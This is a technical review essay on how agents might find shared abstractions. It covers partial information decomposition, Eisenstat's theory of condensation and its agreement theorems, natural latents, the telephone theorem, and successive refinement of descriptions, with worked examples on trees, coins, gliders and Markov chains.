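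Lyu and colleagues also prove a stronger result, which no change to the adding-up rule can avoid. The clearest version, in Lyu, Clark and Raviv's *Structural Impossibility of Antichain-Lattice Partial Information Decomposition* (2026), uses two systems, each with three sources and a three-bit target. In both systems, an observer can recover each target bit from the source with the same number, or from the other two sources together. The atoms record only which sources each piece of information can be recovered from, so they are the same in both systems. In one system the three target bits are independent, and the sources carry 3 bits about the target. In the other, the third target bit is the exclusive-or of the first two, and the sources carry only 2 bits. No formula can therefore calculate the total information from the atoms.

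This undermines Ruthenis's hope that the atoms of PID add up without trouble and that his factors could match them one-to-one. His hierarchy orders the factors only by which sets share them, which leaves out the relation that distinguishes the two systems, although the factors are variables and their joint distribution records how they are related. Answering a different objection in the same discussion, he said that impossibility theorems usually concern very general objects without the structure that makes practical problems solvable. That reply is weak here because the counterexamples consist of a few coin flips and their exclusive-ors, which are his own standard example of synergy.

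Matthias and colleagues prove, without assuming the identity rule, that no decomposition can have all three of these properties: its atoms are never negative, relabelling a variable's values changes nothing, and the redundant information about a two-part target equals the amount about one part plus the amount about the other given the first. A theory of shared levels can hardly give up the relabelling property, because two agents may label the values of their variables differently. It would have to accept negative atoms or give up accounting for a high-level variable piece by piece.

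The commenter thought that decomposing the entropy of the variables themselves, without a target, might be easier, and for three variables it is. Lyu and colleagues use the common part as the redundancy of all three and count the synergy only twice, although it appears under three labels. The parts for the two coins and their exclusive-or then add up to the correct 2 bits. They add that nobody has proposed such a correction for four or more variables. *Synergy as the failure of distributivity* (2024) tries a more general remedy, counting how many times the same information appears in a system.

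### Redundancy over collections of subsets

The most useful alternative from the comments drops the separate search for synergy and defines redundancy over a collection of subsets. A variable is redundant if each subset in the collection determines it. "Dog" is redundant over the head, the paw, the heart and every other set of atoms that is enough to recognise a dog. The subsets may overlap. For example, X₁ and X₂ together could determine a variable, and so could X₂ and X₃ together, even if X₂ alone does not.

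In the secret-sharing example, the collection is the three pairs of shares. Each pair determines the secret, so the secret is redundant over the collection. But each pair also determines every share, so the largest redundant variable is the entire 3.17-bit system, of which the secret is only a part.

Ruthenis replied with an amended definition, which he thought better than his original. Under it, a higher-level variable should contain only what every coarse unit (here, a pair of shares) reveals and no finer unit (here, a single share) does. Any function of the three shares that is independent of each single share is a function of the secret, so the secret is the largest variable that fits the amended definition. An agent that looks for the largest such variable finds the secret and never confuses it with a sum, so two such agents would agree, at least in this example.

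The amended definition describes the right kind of variable but doesn't specify which collection of subsets the agent should use. The commenter's description, every subset from which one can conclude that it is a dog, assumes that the agent already has the concept, and an agent without it has to search. The search covers collections in which no subset contains another. Matthias and colleagues give their number as a Dedekind number minus two, which is 166 for four variables, 7,579 for five and more than 7.8 million for six. This is far fewer than in the original procedure, but still far too many to search when the variables are the atoms of a dog.

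### Units that move or change

Even if an agent picked out exactly the atoms that make up a dog, it would soon need a different set, because dogs move, breathe and grow. *Synthesizing Standalone World-Models, Part 2* addresses this problem, starting with a glider in Conway's Game of Life. In this game, a black cell stays black if two or three of its eight neighbours are black, and a white cell turns black if exactly three are. A glider is a pattern of five black cells that reappears every four steps, one cell further along a diagonal. It always fits in a three-by-three square, but after twelve steps it has completely left the square it started in, so the glider can't be identified with any fixed small group of cells.

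Grouping cells by time helps more than defining the glider as a function of the whole grid, which Ruthenis tried and found quickly became clumsy. Suppose that the grid contains only one glider, that the agent does not know where it started, and that the observed variables are snapshots of the whole grid at different known times instead of cells. Any snapshot reveals the glider's starting position, direction and phase, and these determine every other snapshot. The glider's starting state is therefore an exact natural latent over the snapshots.

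This solves the problem only for a world with one object. If the grid contains forty gliders that never collide, the same method gives one latent that describes all forty, and the agent still has to separate them. One commenter suggested starting with what stands out, such as the cells that changed colour during the last thousand steps, which would at least reveal the glider's trail. Another suggested variables that control how other variables are related. The glider's position would then act as a pointer to the cells the agent should examine next. This seems the most promising of the suggestions because an agent can use one rule to recognise a glider anywhere on the grid, though it still has to learn which variables should serve as pointers.

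A pointer helps less when the parts are of different kinds. Ruthenis gives the example of a two-bit adder, which can be built from logic gates, streams of water or a civilisation of people told to do sums. Philosophers call this multiple realisability. Similarly, an animal need not have eyes, and a person can learn of the same event from a newspaper or by seeing it. The concept "adder" does not determine what the parts are or how many there are, though it may be a good latent over a particular adder's parts once an agent knows how they represent numbers. Here the structure can change from one sample to the next, whereas in most learning problems the learner sees many samples of a fixed structure.

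Ruthenis proposes a probability distribution over the structures themselves. He imagines an agent with unlimited computing power that has worked out which abstractions tend to occur together, giving more weight to simpler combinations. Someone who sees a dog would expect four legs, allow for three, and give almost no weight to twenty heads. They would also expect to find the same dog there a moment later. A democracy is far more likely to consist of people than of star systems throwing asteroids at each other, though both are possible. To recognise something new, the agent tries different transformations of the data, starting with the more probable ones, until a familiar pattern appears. Ruthenis compares this to image-recognition networks that apply the same feature detector at every position in a picture, and wants to extend the idea to every kind of change in representation.

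The proposal clarifies the problem. Without a prior, an agent can map anything onto anything and has no reason to see an adder in one stream of water rather than another. A prior makes the choice of mapping a question of probability, which evidence can help answer. It also handles the three-legged dog better than a list of sufficient subsets does.

However, this mostly restates the problem of finding units. The distribution has to range over all possible abstractions, so defining it requires a language for describing them that already specifies what counts as a part and what counts as the same pattern in different material. The agent must also have computed the distribution, which an embedded agent cannot do. Ruthenis doesn't claim to have an algorithm, and ends by asking readers for ways to formalise the idea.

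A preference for simplicity doesn't make two agents agree either, because the length of a description depends on the language. Between two programming languages, it can differ by as much as the length of a program that translates between them. If that program is 1,000 bits long and each extra bit halves the weight, the agents' prior odds on two structures could differ by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. Enough samples of one fixed structure would outweigh this difference, but Ruthenis's agent has to recognise a new structure from a single sample.

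## Condensation, a theory of many latents at once

Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation (2025) also divides shared information among many latents, but it has no separate step for synergy. It concerns how an agent should store what it knows about a set of variables so that it can answer questions about a few of them without reading everything. Eisenstat proves that two agents who do this well enough will have nearly matching latents.

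The standard theory of compression aims instead to make the whole record as short as possible. A birdwatcher who compresses her diary this way can recover all of it, but she may have to unpack the whole file to look up one heron sighting. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025), a review of Eisenstat's theory, explains the alternative with a story about an information desk.

The clerks at the desk answer questions from a fixed list, using a set of notebooks. Each notebook has a tag for every question it helps to answer. A visitor asks all their questions at once, and a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The set of notebooks is judged only by how little text the clerks have to fetch in total. Shelf space and the work of deriving an answer from the text don't count.

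Suppose one question is about fluid mechanics and another is about population dynamics. Both require differential equations. If each subject's notebook has its own chapter on differential equations, a clerk who gets both questions fetches the same material twice. If the chapter is in a notebook that clerks fetch for every visitor, they often carry it when they don't need it. Clerks fetch the least material if the chapter is in a third notebook, tagged with just those two subjects.

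This depends on visitors being able to ask several questions. If each visitor asked only one, a separate notebook for each question would be as efficient as any other arrangement, and nobody would need to write down what two subjects have in common. If every visitor asked every question, a single compressed volume would be best.

### Latents with tags

In the mathematical version, the questions become **given variables** X₁, …, Xₙ. Eisenstat avoids calling them observed variables because an agent might not observe them directly. They can be anything the agent already believes in and wants to know about.

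The notebooks become latents, with one latent Λ_S for every non-empty set S of givens. The latent Λ_S **contributes** to the givens in S. Many of these latents are usually constants, which correspond to blank notebooks. The latents that contribute to a given must together determine it.

For a question about a set Q of givens, the agent reads every latent that contributes to at least one of them. The **conditioned score** is the cost of doing so:

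score(Q) = Σ H(Λ_S | every Λ_T whose set T contains S and more), over all S that overlap Q

The entropies are conditional because a clerk who fetches a specialised notebook also fetches the more general ones above it. The specialised notebook can therefore use shorthand that makes sense only alongside the general ones. Eisenstat also defines a simple score, which adds up the unconditional entropies and so measures each notebook as though someone had to understand it alone.

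The previous section's firs with green, pale blue or dark blue needles show the difference. An agent can attach "green or blue", which can also be learned from the acacias, to all the trees, and the shade of blue to the firs. The first takes 0.918 bits. The second takes 1 bit when the needles are blue and none when they are green, or 0.667 bits on average. The total is 1.585 bits, exactly the entropy of the colour. The simple score would count some of this information twice, as Ruthenis's procedure did.

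No arrangement can score below H(X_Q), the joint entropy of the variables in question. A **perfect condensation** is an arrangement whose conditioned score equals this minimum for every question.

### The forest, condensed

The toy forest of two firs and two acacias has a perfect condensation. Latent A, the fact about thick bark, contributes to all four trees. B₁, the firs' blue needles, contributes to the two firs, B₂, the acacias' thorns, to the two acacias, and C, the fire, to the two hill trees. The other eleven latents are constants. The table compares how many bits this arrangement and two simpler ones require.

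| Question | Lowest possible | Condensed | One notebook per tree | One notebook for everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valley fir | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Both firs | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 |
| Both valley trees | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Both hill trees | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| All four trees | 4 | 4 | 10 | 4 |

The condensed version reaches the minimum for the other ten questions too. If each tree also had a height unrelated to anything else, each height would go into a latent that contributes only to that tree.

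The sets in a condensation can overlap, unlike the groups in a stack of natural latents, so the agent keeps both the fire and the details of the species. The fir on the hill is below both the needles and the fire, although neither the set of firs nor the set of hill trees contains the other. The latents therefore form a lattice, in which a variable can be below several unrelated latents, rather than a tree with a single branch leading to each variable.

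### When a perfect condensation exists

The gap between a score and its minimum has two parts. Writing Λ_Q for all the latents that the agent reads to answer Q,

score(Q) − H(X_Q) = [score(Q) − H(Λ_Q)] + H(Λ_Q | X_Q)

Neither part can be negative. The part in square brackets measures how much the latents depend on each other beyond what the more general latents explain. The other part is the uncertainty about the latents that remains once the givens in the question are known, so it penalises irrelevant detail in the notebooks.

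A perfect condensation makes both parts zero, and Eisenstat proves that this is equivalent to two conditions:

- Any given variable determines every latent that contributes to it.
- The latents form a Bayes net in which the arrows run from latents with larger sets to latents whose sets lie inside them.

The first is the strong redundancy condition again, applied to every latent at once. In the forest example, it must be possible to learn the facts about bark, needles and fire from the hill fir alone. The second is a form of mediation, in which everything that contributes to one given is independent of everything that contributes to another, once the latents the two givens share are known.

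Both conditions can fail for familiar examples. For two flips of one of the bent coins, the natural choice is to let the coin's identity contribute to both flips and then record each flip separately. To answer a question about one flip, the agent then reads 1.47 bits, although the flip has only 1 bit of entropy. The excess arises because the agent also reads which coin it was, and one flip leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about that. If the givens are batches of five flips, the excess for one batch is about 0.04 bits.

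A larger example from 2026 has 36 points in a plane, divided into four clusters that form two groups. The clusters in a group are close together, and all four have roughly the same shape, which can be round or slanted in either of two directions. One model of the data is a chain that describes each point given the ones before it. Answering a question about all 36 points with the chain requires reading as little information as possible, but rebuilding the last point alone requires reading the whole chain. A second model stores everything in a single block of random numbers, which a neural network turns into the points. This model is efficient only for questions about all the points.

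A third model has separate latents for each cluster's centre, each group's centre and the common shape. Its scores are much closer to the minimum for most questions, and the remaining excess equals the uncertainty about these latents after seeing the points in question. A single point gives a fairly good estimate of its cluster's centre but almost no information about the shape, so if the three shapes are equally likely, uncertainty about the shape can add as much as 1.58 bits to the score for a one-point question. The example favours the intuitive hierarchy over the alternatives, but it compares only models that someone proposed. The theory does not include a method for finding a good condensation, and with 36 givens there are about 69 billion sets to which a latent could contribute.

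### What two agents must have in common

If two agents each have a perfect condensation of the same givens, their individual latents need not match. As before, one agent might record the colour of the firs' needles while another records only whether B₁ matches A. They would need A to translate between the two.

Eisenstat's exact agreement theorem therefore concerns a latent and everything above it. The **cone** above a set S consists of every latent that contributes to all the givens in S, and possibly to others. By the theorem, each agent's cone above any S is a function of the other agent's cone above S. In the forest, the cone above the two firs consists of A and the needle bit, and both agents have the same information in that cone however they record it.

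X₁ and X₂ each determine the cone above them, by the first condition for a perfect condensation, and the cone mediates between them, by the second. The cone is therefore an exact natural latent over the pair, which makes it their common part. The argument extends to larger sets by adding givens one at a time. The common part depends only on the probabilities of the givens, so two agents who agree on those must have the same cones, up to labels.

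For imperfect condensations, Eisenstat's approximate theorem bounds how much uncertainty about one agent's cone remains once you know a chosen collection of the other agent's latents. The bound depends on two kinds of error: the uncertainty about the first agent's cone after seeing various subsets of the givens, and the amount by which the second agent's latents violate the Bayes net condition, measured as conditional mutual information.

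The collection can be somewhat larger than the matching cone, because some information may end up in nearby latents. Suppose one of a hundred firs is a bare stump. One agent might attach the needle colour to all hundred firs, while another attaches it only to the 99 that have needles. The second agent's cone above all hundred firs then lacks the colour, but a collection that includes latents contributing to 99 of them contains it.

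To see how large the bound is in a simple case, suppose that every score in both condensations is within ε of the minimum. For two givens, each given then determines the first agent's cone above them to within ε, and the second agent's cone mediates between the two givens to within ε. The second agent's cone therefore determines the first's to within 3ε, by the theorem that a mediator determines a redundant latent. Each further given adds at most 2ε, so the bound for k givens is (2k − 1)ε.

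If ε is 0.05 bits, this gives 0.15 bits for two trees and 0.35 bits for all four. Choosing which givens to compare can often tighten the bound. If the hill fir and the valley acacia share no latent except the one for all four trees, comparing those two is enough to bound the top latent at 0.15 bits. The bound on disagreement here depends on how many givens someone needs to compare to isolate a cone, whereas with stacked natural latents it more than doubled at every level.

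### The exclusive-or again

Perfect condensations do not always exist, even approximately. Demski attributes this to the fact that interaction information can be negative. For three variables, interaction information is

I(X; Y) − I(X; Y | Z)

The mutual information between X and Y minus their mutual information given Z is positive when Z accounts for something X and Y share, and negative when knowing Z makes them share more. In a perfect condensation of three given variables, this difference must equal the entropy of the latent that contributes to all three. For two independent fair bits and their exclusive-or, it is 0 − 1 = −1 bit. Entropy cannot be negative, so these three variables have no perfect condensation.

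An agent can choose which questions require extra bits, but it can't eliminate the excess. The table gives this excess for three ways of storing the system.

| Arrangement | X alone | Y alone | Z alone | Any two | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bit in its own notebook | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| X contributes to X and Z; Y contributes to Y and Z | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| X and Y together contribute to everything | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

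Under any arrangement, the excesses for X, Y, Z and all three together add up to at least 1 bit. At least one of the four must therefore be a quarter of a bit or more, so the failure is not just a matter of small errors.

The middle arrangement treats Z as an effect of X and Y, as a commenter suggested for Ruthenis's procedure. The choice of which variable to treat as the effect is just as arbitrary here. The agreement theorem gives only a weak guarantee to two agents who choose differently, because their errors are large.

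The three-share secret has the same problem on a larger scale. Any two shares are independent, but given the third, each determines the other. The interaction information is −1.58 bits, and the excesses add up to at least 1.58 bits. So condensation measures how badly a given arrangement handles wholes that depend on many parts at once, but it does not solve the problem.

### Natural latents inside a condensation

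Work from 2026 connects condensation to natural latents in both directions. For any set of givens in an approximate condensation, all the latents that contribute to at least two members of the set together form an approximate weak natural latent over it. They mediate between the givens because each remaining part belongs to only one given. They can still be recovered when any one given is removed, because each contributes to another given that reveals it.

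If almost all the information shared within the set is in latents that contribute to every member, the result is also a strong natural latent. In the forest, any pair of trees meets this requirement, so the natural latents over pairs are the same as before. The four trees together do not, so the latent over all four is only weak.

A single condensation thus contains the natural latents for many different groupings. The three people who each see two of the coin flips A, B and C have no strong natural latent, but they have a perfect condensation. In it, each flip is a latent that contributes to the two people who see it, and no latent contributes to all three.

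Conversely, any natural latent yields a simple condensation. The natural latent contributes to all the givens, each given has its own latent for the remaining information, and every other latent is constant. If the mediation error and the redundancy errors are at most ε, every score is within 2ε of the minimum, because both kinds of error add to the score.

Wentworth and Lorell's exact translation theorem for two natural latents then follows from Eisenstat's theorem. Two natural latents over the same variables become the top latents of two perfect condensations. Nothing is above the top, so each cone is just the latent itself, and each latent must determine the other. Condensation extends this result to many latents, but guarantees a match between cones instead of individual latents. Both theories still require the agents to assign the same probabilities to the starting variables.

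According to Demski, Eisenstat thinks Wentworth's approach assumes too strongly that there is one correct way to represent the world, and he himself is more interested in what agents can have in common. But Eisenstat's current theorems describe conditions under which there is one correct set of latents, up to relabelling.

### Merging and choosing the givens

Condensation depends less than stacking does on how the variables are grouped. If an agent has a perfect condensation and merges some of the givens into larger units, the same latents, with their tags updated, form a perfect condensation of the merged variables.

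For example, if we merge the two firs into one variable and the two acacias into another, A and C contribute to both variables, B₁ only to the firs, and B₂ only to the acacias. Two agents who group the trees differently can therefore still translate between their groupings if both keep the full condensation of the individual trees.

However, a good condensation of larger units does not always extend to the smaller units within them. If X and Y are merged into one given variable and their exclusive-or, Z, is the other, then Z can contribute to both variables and X to the merged pair alone. Every score is then perfect, although the three separate bits have no perfect condensation. The bent coins also condense well in batches of five but badly one flip at a time. So the agents can regroup freely only if they have a good condensation at the finest level, where they are least likely to have one.

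A 2026 experiment shows how much the choice of givens matters in practice. The experimenter took candidate latents from the internal activity of language models and computed their condensation scores, using positions in a passage of text as the givens. For eight-word openings of children's stories, some of the latents scored better than storing each word separately. One detected the opening "once upon a time there was a", which determines the words in seven positions. For random windows of web text, every method scored within about 0.1 bits of storing the words separately.

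Web text may still have shared concepts. A concept such as the topic of a sentence can affect the third word in one window and the ninth in another, so it does not belong to any fixed set of positions. A moving glider raises the same problem. The experimenter also did not test whether two good condensations agree, so the results support using the score to compare latents but are no evidence for agreement.

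### Relaxing the conditions

A perfect condensation requires every given to reveal all the latents that contribute to it, so a single given that fails to do so rules it out. In a 2026 list of research directions, Eisenstat proposes a weaker condition, **almost perfect condensation**. It only requires a latent to be recoverable from a selection that includes more than a certain number of the givens to which it contributes. It keeps an approximate form of the Bayes net condition and limits the number of latents involved.

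His example uses many dice with unknown biases. Each observation is the sum of two rolls, each from a different die, so an agent learns little about either die from one observation. But each die contributes to many observations, and the agent can learn its bias from enough of them. The biases can then serve as the latents in an almost perfect condensation, even though they would be very poor latents under the original conditions.

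Eisenstat expects the latents of two agents to match one to one if they are also **well separated**, meaning that any two latents in a model contribute to sufficiently different sets of givens. Without good separation in either model, a small set of one agent's latents should still determine each latent of the other. He has outlined these results but has not published full proofs. Another researcher, who worked through two cases, also expects the one-to-one match to hold but thinks it may need an extra assumption.

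The weaker condition admits the exclusive-or if the agent requires any two givens to reveal a latent. The whole system can then be a single latent that contributes to all three bits. But this latent is a copy of the system, so it does not explain how the parts are related. A good theory needs conditions that exclude copies like this one while still covering ordinary concepts.

Counting givens is also a crude way to measure how much they reveal. Suppose the givens are the colours of points in a picture and the latent is the approximate shape of a region. A hundred points scattered across the region reveal its shape much better than a hundred points in one corner. Eisenstat suggests replacing the count with a coverage rule, for example that every part of the region must be close to some selected point. The agent would then need a reason to choose one rule over another, and Eisenstat would like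 that choice to be nearly unique too.

The harder problem is that many things have structure at every scale. In a picture of a tree, one latent might describe the whole tree and another a single branch. An agent may need to see the branch to get the overall shape right, so information about the tree mixes with information about the branch. A scattered sample of points would keep the two apart if the tree were enormous and the branches tiny, but most pictures have branches of many sizes in between.

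A random walk is a simpler case. A walker steps up or down every second, and the givens are the walker's positions at different times. One agent divides the walk near the middle, uses the position there as the top latent, and then divides each half in the same way. Conditional on the position at a cut, the earlier positions are independent of the later ones, so the Bayes net condition holds exactly.

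A second agent can do the same with different cuts. Both models are good, but their latents do not match one to one, because the two sets are positions at different times. Eisenstat expects a few of one agent's latents to approximately determine each of the other's. The agents could still translate between their models, but a variable near the top of one hierarchy might correspond to several variables from different levels of the other. So we should not expect the hierarchies to agree level by level in systems without a clear separation of scales.

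### Relevance and the cost of reading

In a follow-up to his review, Demski calls the benefit of condensation "local relevance", meaning that an agent can answer a typical question from a small part of what it has stored. For example, the minus sign alone shows that a number is negative, whereas judging the quality of a painting requires looking at the whole canvas. The tags, like a library catalogue, direct the agent to the relevant part.

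But the score measures only how much an agent has to read. A notebook containing a short program that takes a century to run would score no worse than one containing a list of answers of the same length. Demski regards this as a serious limitation of condensation as a model of thought.

He also finds the rule for fetching notebooks artificial. It would seem more natural for a general notebook to contain instructions for deciding which others to fetch. But if storage carries no penalty, the best policy is then to write a separate compressed answer for every combination of questions, and the clerks have no reason to keep shared concepts. Penalizing storage as well as fetching would give them a reason to share material. Demski suggests a theory of abstraction might come from the trade-off between storage and fetching, but nobody has yet worked this out.

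A further difficulty arises if the notebooks contain actual strings of symbols instead of random variables. *A way to think about Condensation in the algorithmic setting* (2026) gives one case where this version works and one where it does not. It works for a picture of a red square, where all the pixels in the square depend on the same three strings, so answering a question about the whole square requires reading no more than answering a question about one pixel. It does not work for a random sequence of bits, 70% of them ones, where the desired condensation has one string for the 70% and a short string for each bit.

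A thousand such bits carry about 881 bits of information, but a thousand separate strings need at least 1,000 bits, since no useful string is shorter than one bit. The agent can ignore the 70%, or it can compress the bits in groups, but then looking up just one takes more work. In a follow-up, Demski suggests letting symbols count for different numbers of bits. A one would count for 0.51 bits and a zero for 1.74, which gives the right average of 0.88 bits per symbol without mixing neighbouring bits together. He isn't sure how best to develop this into a full theory.

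### Whether condensation gives levels

Perfect condensations pass three of the five tests for levels that fit together. They pass nesting because any latent that contributes to all four trees also contributes to both firs, so the cone above the trees is part of the cone above the firs. They pass route independence because each cone is the common part of its givens, regardless of the order in which an agent compares them. They pass agreement between agents, provided the agents compare cones.

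The levels reflect only how widely variables share information. "Thick bark" is above "blue needles" because it applies to more of the trees. The fire is neither above nor below the needles. This gives an ordering of kinds, along with other overlapping facts. As with stacked natural latents, no latent can carry more information than the smallest given to which it contributes. Almost perfect condensation loosens this limit by letting several givens together reveal a latent, so it is more likely to include wholes such as storms and cows.

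Condensation also does not treat time specially. An agent can include a system's states at different moments among the givens, but the score does not favour variables that predict their own future. If the givens are snapshots of the six-toothed gear taken at known times, any one snapshot shows which tooth is at the top and therefore determines all the other snapshots. The perfect condensation then has a single latent, the exact starting tooth, which has 2.58 bits and contributes to every snapshot.

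Colour and letter do not appear as separate latents, although each predicts its own future perfectly and would be easier to track. An agent that wanted to know only the next colour would have to find the colour level some other way. The condensation also does not determine what happens when someone pulls the lever, because the snapshot probabilities describe only a gear that nobody has touched.

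## Summaries at growing distance and coarser grain

A condensation ranks latents by how many variables they contribute to. Another way to rank information is by how far away it still matters. Someone touching a running gearbox can feel the gears rattle, someone across the room can tell only how fast they are turning, and someone in the next town can't tell even that. If each distance has its own summary, and each summary is a function of the ones for shorter distances, the summaries form a hierarchy without anyone having to classify objects, such as deciding which trees are firs.

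### The telephone theorem

Wentworth tried this approach in 2021, in *The Telephone Theorem*. The name comes from the game in which players whisper a message down a line. A player who can't tell whether they heard "fish" or "dish" has lost only part of the message, but enough such errors destroy the wording completely. A feature of the message survives a long line only if nearly every player passes it on almost perfectly, as they might with its length.

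The messages form a Markov chain, M₀ → M₁ → M₂ → …. In a physical system, the messages are the states of successive layers. Given the state of any layer, everything before it is independent of everything after it. Between a hot toaster and a distant thermometer, the layers are shells of air. For a sealed box of gas, they can be snapshots of all the molecules at successive times.

Passing on a message cannot add information about M₀. The amount that disappears at each step is

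I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁)

All these losses together cannot exceed the information that M₁ had about M₀. If that amount is finite, the loss per step must shrink towards zero. When a step loses nothing at all, Mₙ and Mₙ₊₁ give the same probabilities for M₀ whenever the two occur together. Writing fₙ(Mₙ) for the distribution P(M₀ | Mₙ), this means

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

Wentworth calls such an equation a deterministic constraint. It is the redundancy condition applied to two neighbouring layers, because either layer alone determines the shared value. Since fₙ(Mₙ) contains all the information Mₙ has about M₀, only information that such constraints carry can persist as n grows. In the box of gas, the constraints are that energy, volume and the number of molecules stay constant.

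In most systems the losses approach zero without reaching it, so the constraints hold only in the limit. Erik and colleagues proved a formal version of this, in which fₙ(Mₙ) converges to a single random variable, meaning that the chance of it differing from that variable by more than any given amount falls to zero.

In Wentworth's example of a constraint that holds only in the limit, someone cuts two new pieces of string to match an original, with a typical error of 1 mm each, and throws the original away. They then do the same with each new piece, and so on. After 20 rounds there are about a million pieces, and a single piece typically differs from the original by 4.5 mm. But the average of all the pieces differs by only about 1 mm, and the next round changes that average by less than a thousandth of a millimetre. The average is never exactly the same in any two rounds, but it still carries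 information about the original length after any number of them.

One commenter thought the theorem was close to a tautology. On this reading, the first half is true by definition, since the conditional distribution P(M₀ | Mₙ) is all one needs from Mₙ to predict M₀. The second half is that information cannot keep disappearing forever. Neither half gives a way to find quantities such as temperature or average length in a new system. The commenter also noted that M₀ stays fixed in the theorem while the summarised layer moves further away, so the theorem doesn't establish that a summary of something nearby is enough to predict many different things far away.

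### Exact summaries nest but seldom shrink

To get levels, it is better to keep the summarised state fixed and move the target away. Suppose an agent knows the present state X₀ of a Markov chain and wants to predict its state t steps later. The exact summary for that purpose is the distribution Sₜ = P(Xₜ | X₀), which is a function of X₀. For one step further,

P(Xₜ₊₁ = y | X₀) = Σ P(Xₜ = x | X₀) × P(Xₜ₊₁ = y | Xₜ = x)

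where the sum runs over all states x. The second factor does not involve X₀, so Sₜ determines Sₜ₊₁. The summaries for longer and longer distances therefore pass the nesting test exactly, in every Markov chain.

The telephone theorem's summaries generally do not nest in this way. The layer Mₙ₊₁ contains fresh noise, so P(M₀ | Mₙ₊₁) cannot be computed exactly from Mₙ. For example, if the message is one bit that sometimes flips, its current value does not determine its next value.

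Exact nesting is of little use by itself, because the summaries hardly ever get smaller. Two present states have the same summary only if they lead to exactly the same probabilities for every future state.

A simple example is a system of three independent bits that start as fair coin flips. At each step, bit A flips with probability 0.001, B with probability 0.05 and C with probability 0.5. If a bit flips with probability p per step, the probability that it differs from its starting value after t steps is (1 − (1 − 2p)ᵗ)/2. The table gives the mutual information, in bits, between each bit's starting value and its later value.

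| Steps | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.72 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0 |

C drops out of the exact summary after one step, but A and B remain in it at every finite distance. The exact summary for 50 steps therefore has 2 bits of entropy, although it carries only 0.72 bits about the future, of which B contributes 0.00002. In the infinite limit, which the telephone theorem describes, neither A nor B has any effect. So the exact summaries have one level at every finite distance and an empty one at infinity, but no level containing only A, the one variable worth remembering at 50 steps.

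An agent can get more useful levels by dropping any bit that contributes less than some threshold. With a threshold of 0.01 bits, it keeps A and B for the first 20 steps, A alone until about step 1,070, and then nothing. With a threshold of 0.001 bits, it drops B at step 32 and A at about step 1,640. Both thresholds give the same levels with different boundaries.

This works because A lasts about fifty times as long as B. If the system had a hundred bits whose flip probabilities were spread evenly between those of A and B, they would fade one after another, and the threshold alone would determine where one level ended and the next began. Erik and colleagues raise the open question of whether there are clearly separate scales of abstraction or whether one can move smoothly between them. They suggest looking for plateaus, ranges of distance over which the information hardly falls. If A flipped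 only one time in a million, the total would stay within 0.01 bits of 1 from step 30 to step 800. A plateau like this would give two agents with different thresholds a reason to recognise the same level.

### When the best rough summaries nest

In the three-bit system the rough summaries nest, because the agent drops whole bits and never needs them again. But an agent with limited memory may do better with rough summaries that don't nest.

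Suppose the state consists of one bit A, which flips with probability 0.05 per step, and two bits B₁ and B₂, which stay fixed until midnight and then take new random values. Shortly before midnight, an agent has room for two bits in its detailed model, for predicting the next step, and one bit in its rough model, for predicting tomorrow. The best detailed model contains B₁ and B₂, which give 2 bits of information about the next step. The best rough model contains A, because the current values of B₁ and B₂ give no information about tomorrow. The rough model is therefore not a function of the detailed one. To make the two nest, the agent has to either replace one of the B bits in the detailed model with A, which lowers the information about the next step to 1.71 bits, or make room there for a third bit.

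The exact summaries of the same system do nest, because the summary for the next step contains all three bits and the summary for tomorrow contains only A. The failure to nest comes from limited memory, which is also what gave an embedded agent a reason to use levels.

Information theorists study a simpler version of this problem, in which every level describes the same thing to a different accuracy. An image file might begin with a rough picture and then add detail, so that a viewer can stop the download at any time. In Equitz and Cover (1991), in *Successive Refinement of Information*, the question is when such a file can be as short as possible at every stage. For a source X and an error measure, the smallest number of bits per symbol that keeps the average error at or below D is the rate–distortion function:

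R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all descriptions X̂ of X with average error at most D

Let X̂₁ be a best description at the larger error D₁, and X̂₂ a best description at the smaller error D₂. By their theorem, one can extend the rough description to the fine one without wasting bits if and only if X̂₁ and X̂₂ can be chosen so that

I(X; X̂₁ | X̂₂) = 0

The rough description must add no information about the source beyond what the fine description contains. If the rough description is a function of X, this requirement is equivalent to the nesting condition.

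In one direction of the proof, a reader who has received both stages knows both descriptions, which together carry I(X; X̂₂) + I(X; X̂₁ | X̂₂) bits about the source. The first term already uses the whole allowance R(D₂), so the second must be zero. For the other direction, Equitz and Cover construct a tree-shaped code in which each rough description branches into its possible refinements. This code reaches the minimum only in the limit of long sequences.

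Short descriptions can fail to nest even for a normal distribution. With one bit to describe a standard normal variable, the best choice is to record whether it is positive or negative. With two bits, the best four intervals have boundaries at 0 and ±0.98, so they split the earlier two. With three bits, the best eight intervals have boundaries at 0, ±0.50, ±1.05 and ±1.75. Someone who knows only that the value is between 0.50 and 1.05 can't tell which side of 0.98 it is on, so the three-bit description doesn't determine the two-bit one. This problem disappears for long sequences of independent normal variables described together, with error measured as squared error.

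A three-symbol source fails even for long sequences. The symbols are 1, 2 and 3, and 2 is rare, with a probability p below about 17%. The error is the distance between the true symbol and the guess. At a certain level of accuracy, the best description uses only the guesses 1 and 3, but at a lower level it also uses 2, as a compromise when it is unclear whether the symbol is 1 or 3.

Both values of the fine description leave the probability of the middle symbol at exactly p, so anything an agent computes from that description must leave it at p too. But in the rough description, a guess of 2 makes the middle symbol more likely, so the rough description contains information that the fine one lacks.

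Equitz and Cover show that any source with finitely many symbols is refinable if the error measure only counts wrong guesses. But Nayak, Tuncel and colleagues show in *Successive Refinement of Vector Sources Under Individual Distortion Criteria* that refinement can fail for a pair of Gaussian variables when each has its own error limit. This happens only for some limits, and it never happens for a single Gaussian variable.

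Levels of description usually differ in subject as well as accuracy. The information bottleneck, a compression method, specifies the subject through a relevance variable, which is whatever the summary should help to predict. *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (2017) allows each layer its own relevance variable and proves that refinement can then fail. In its counterexample, the source is a pair of independent variables, one relevant to the first layer and the other to the second. The most efficient description for the second layer leaves out everything that the first layer needs.

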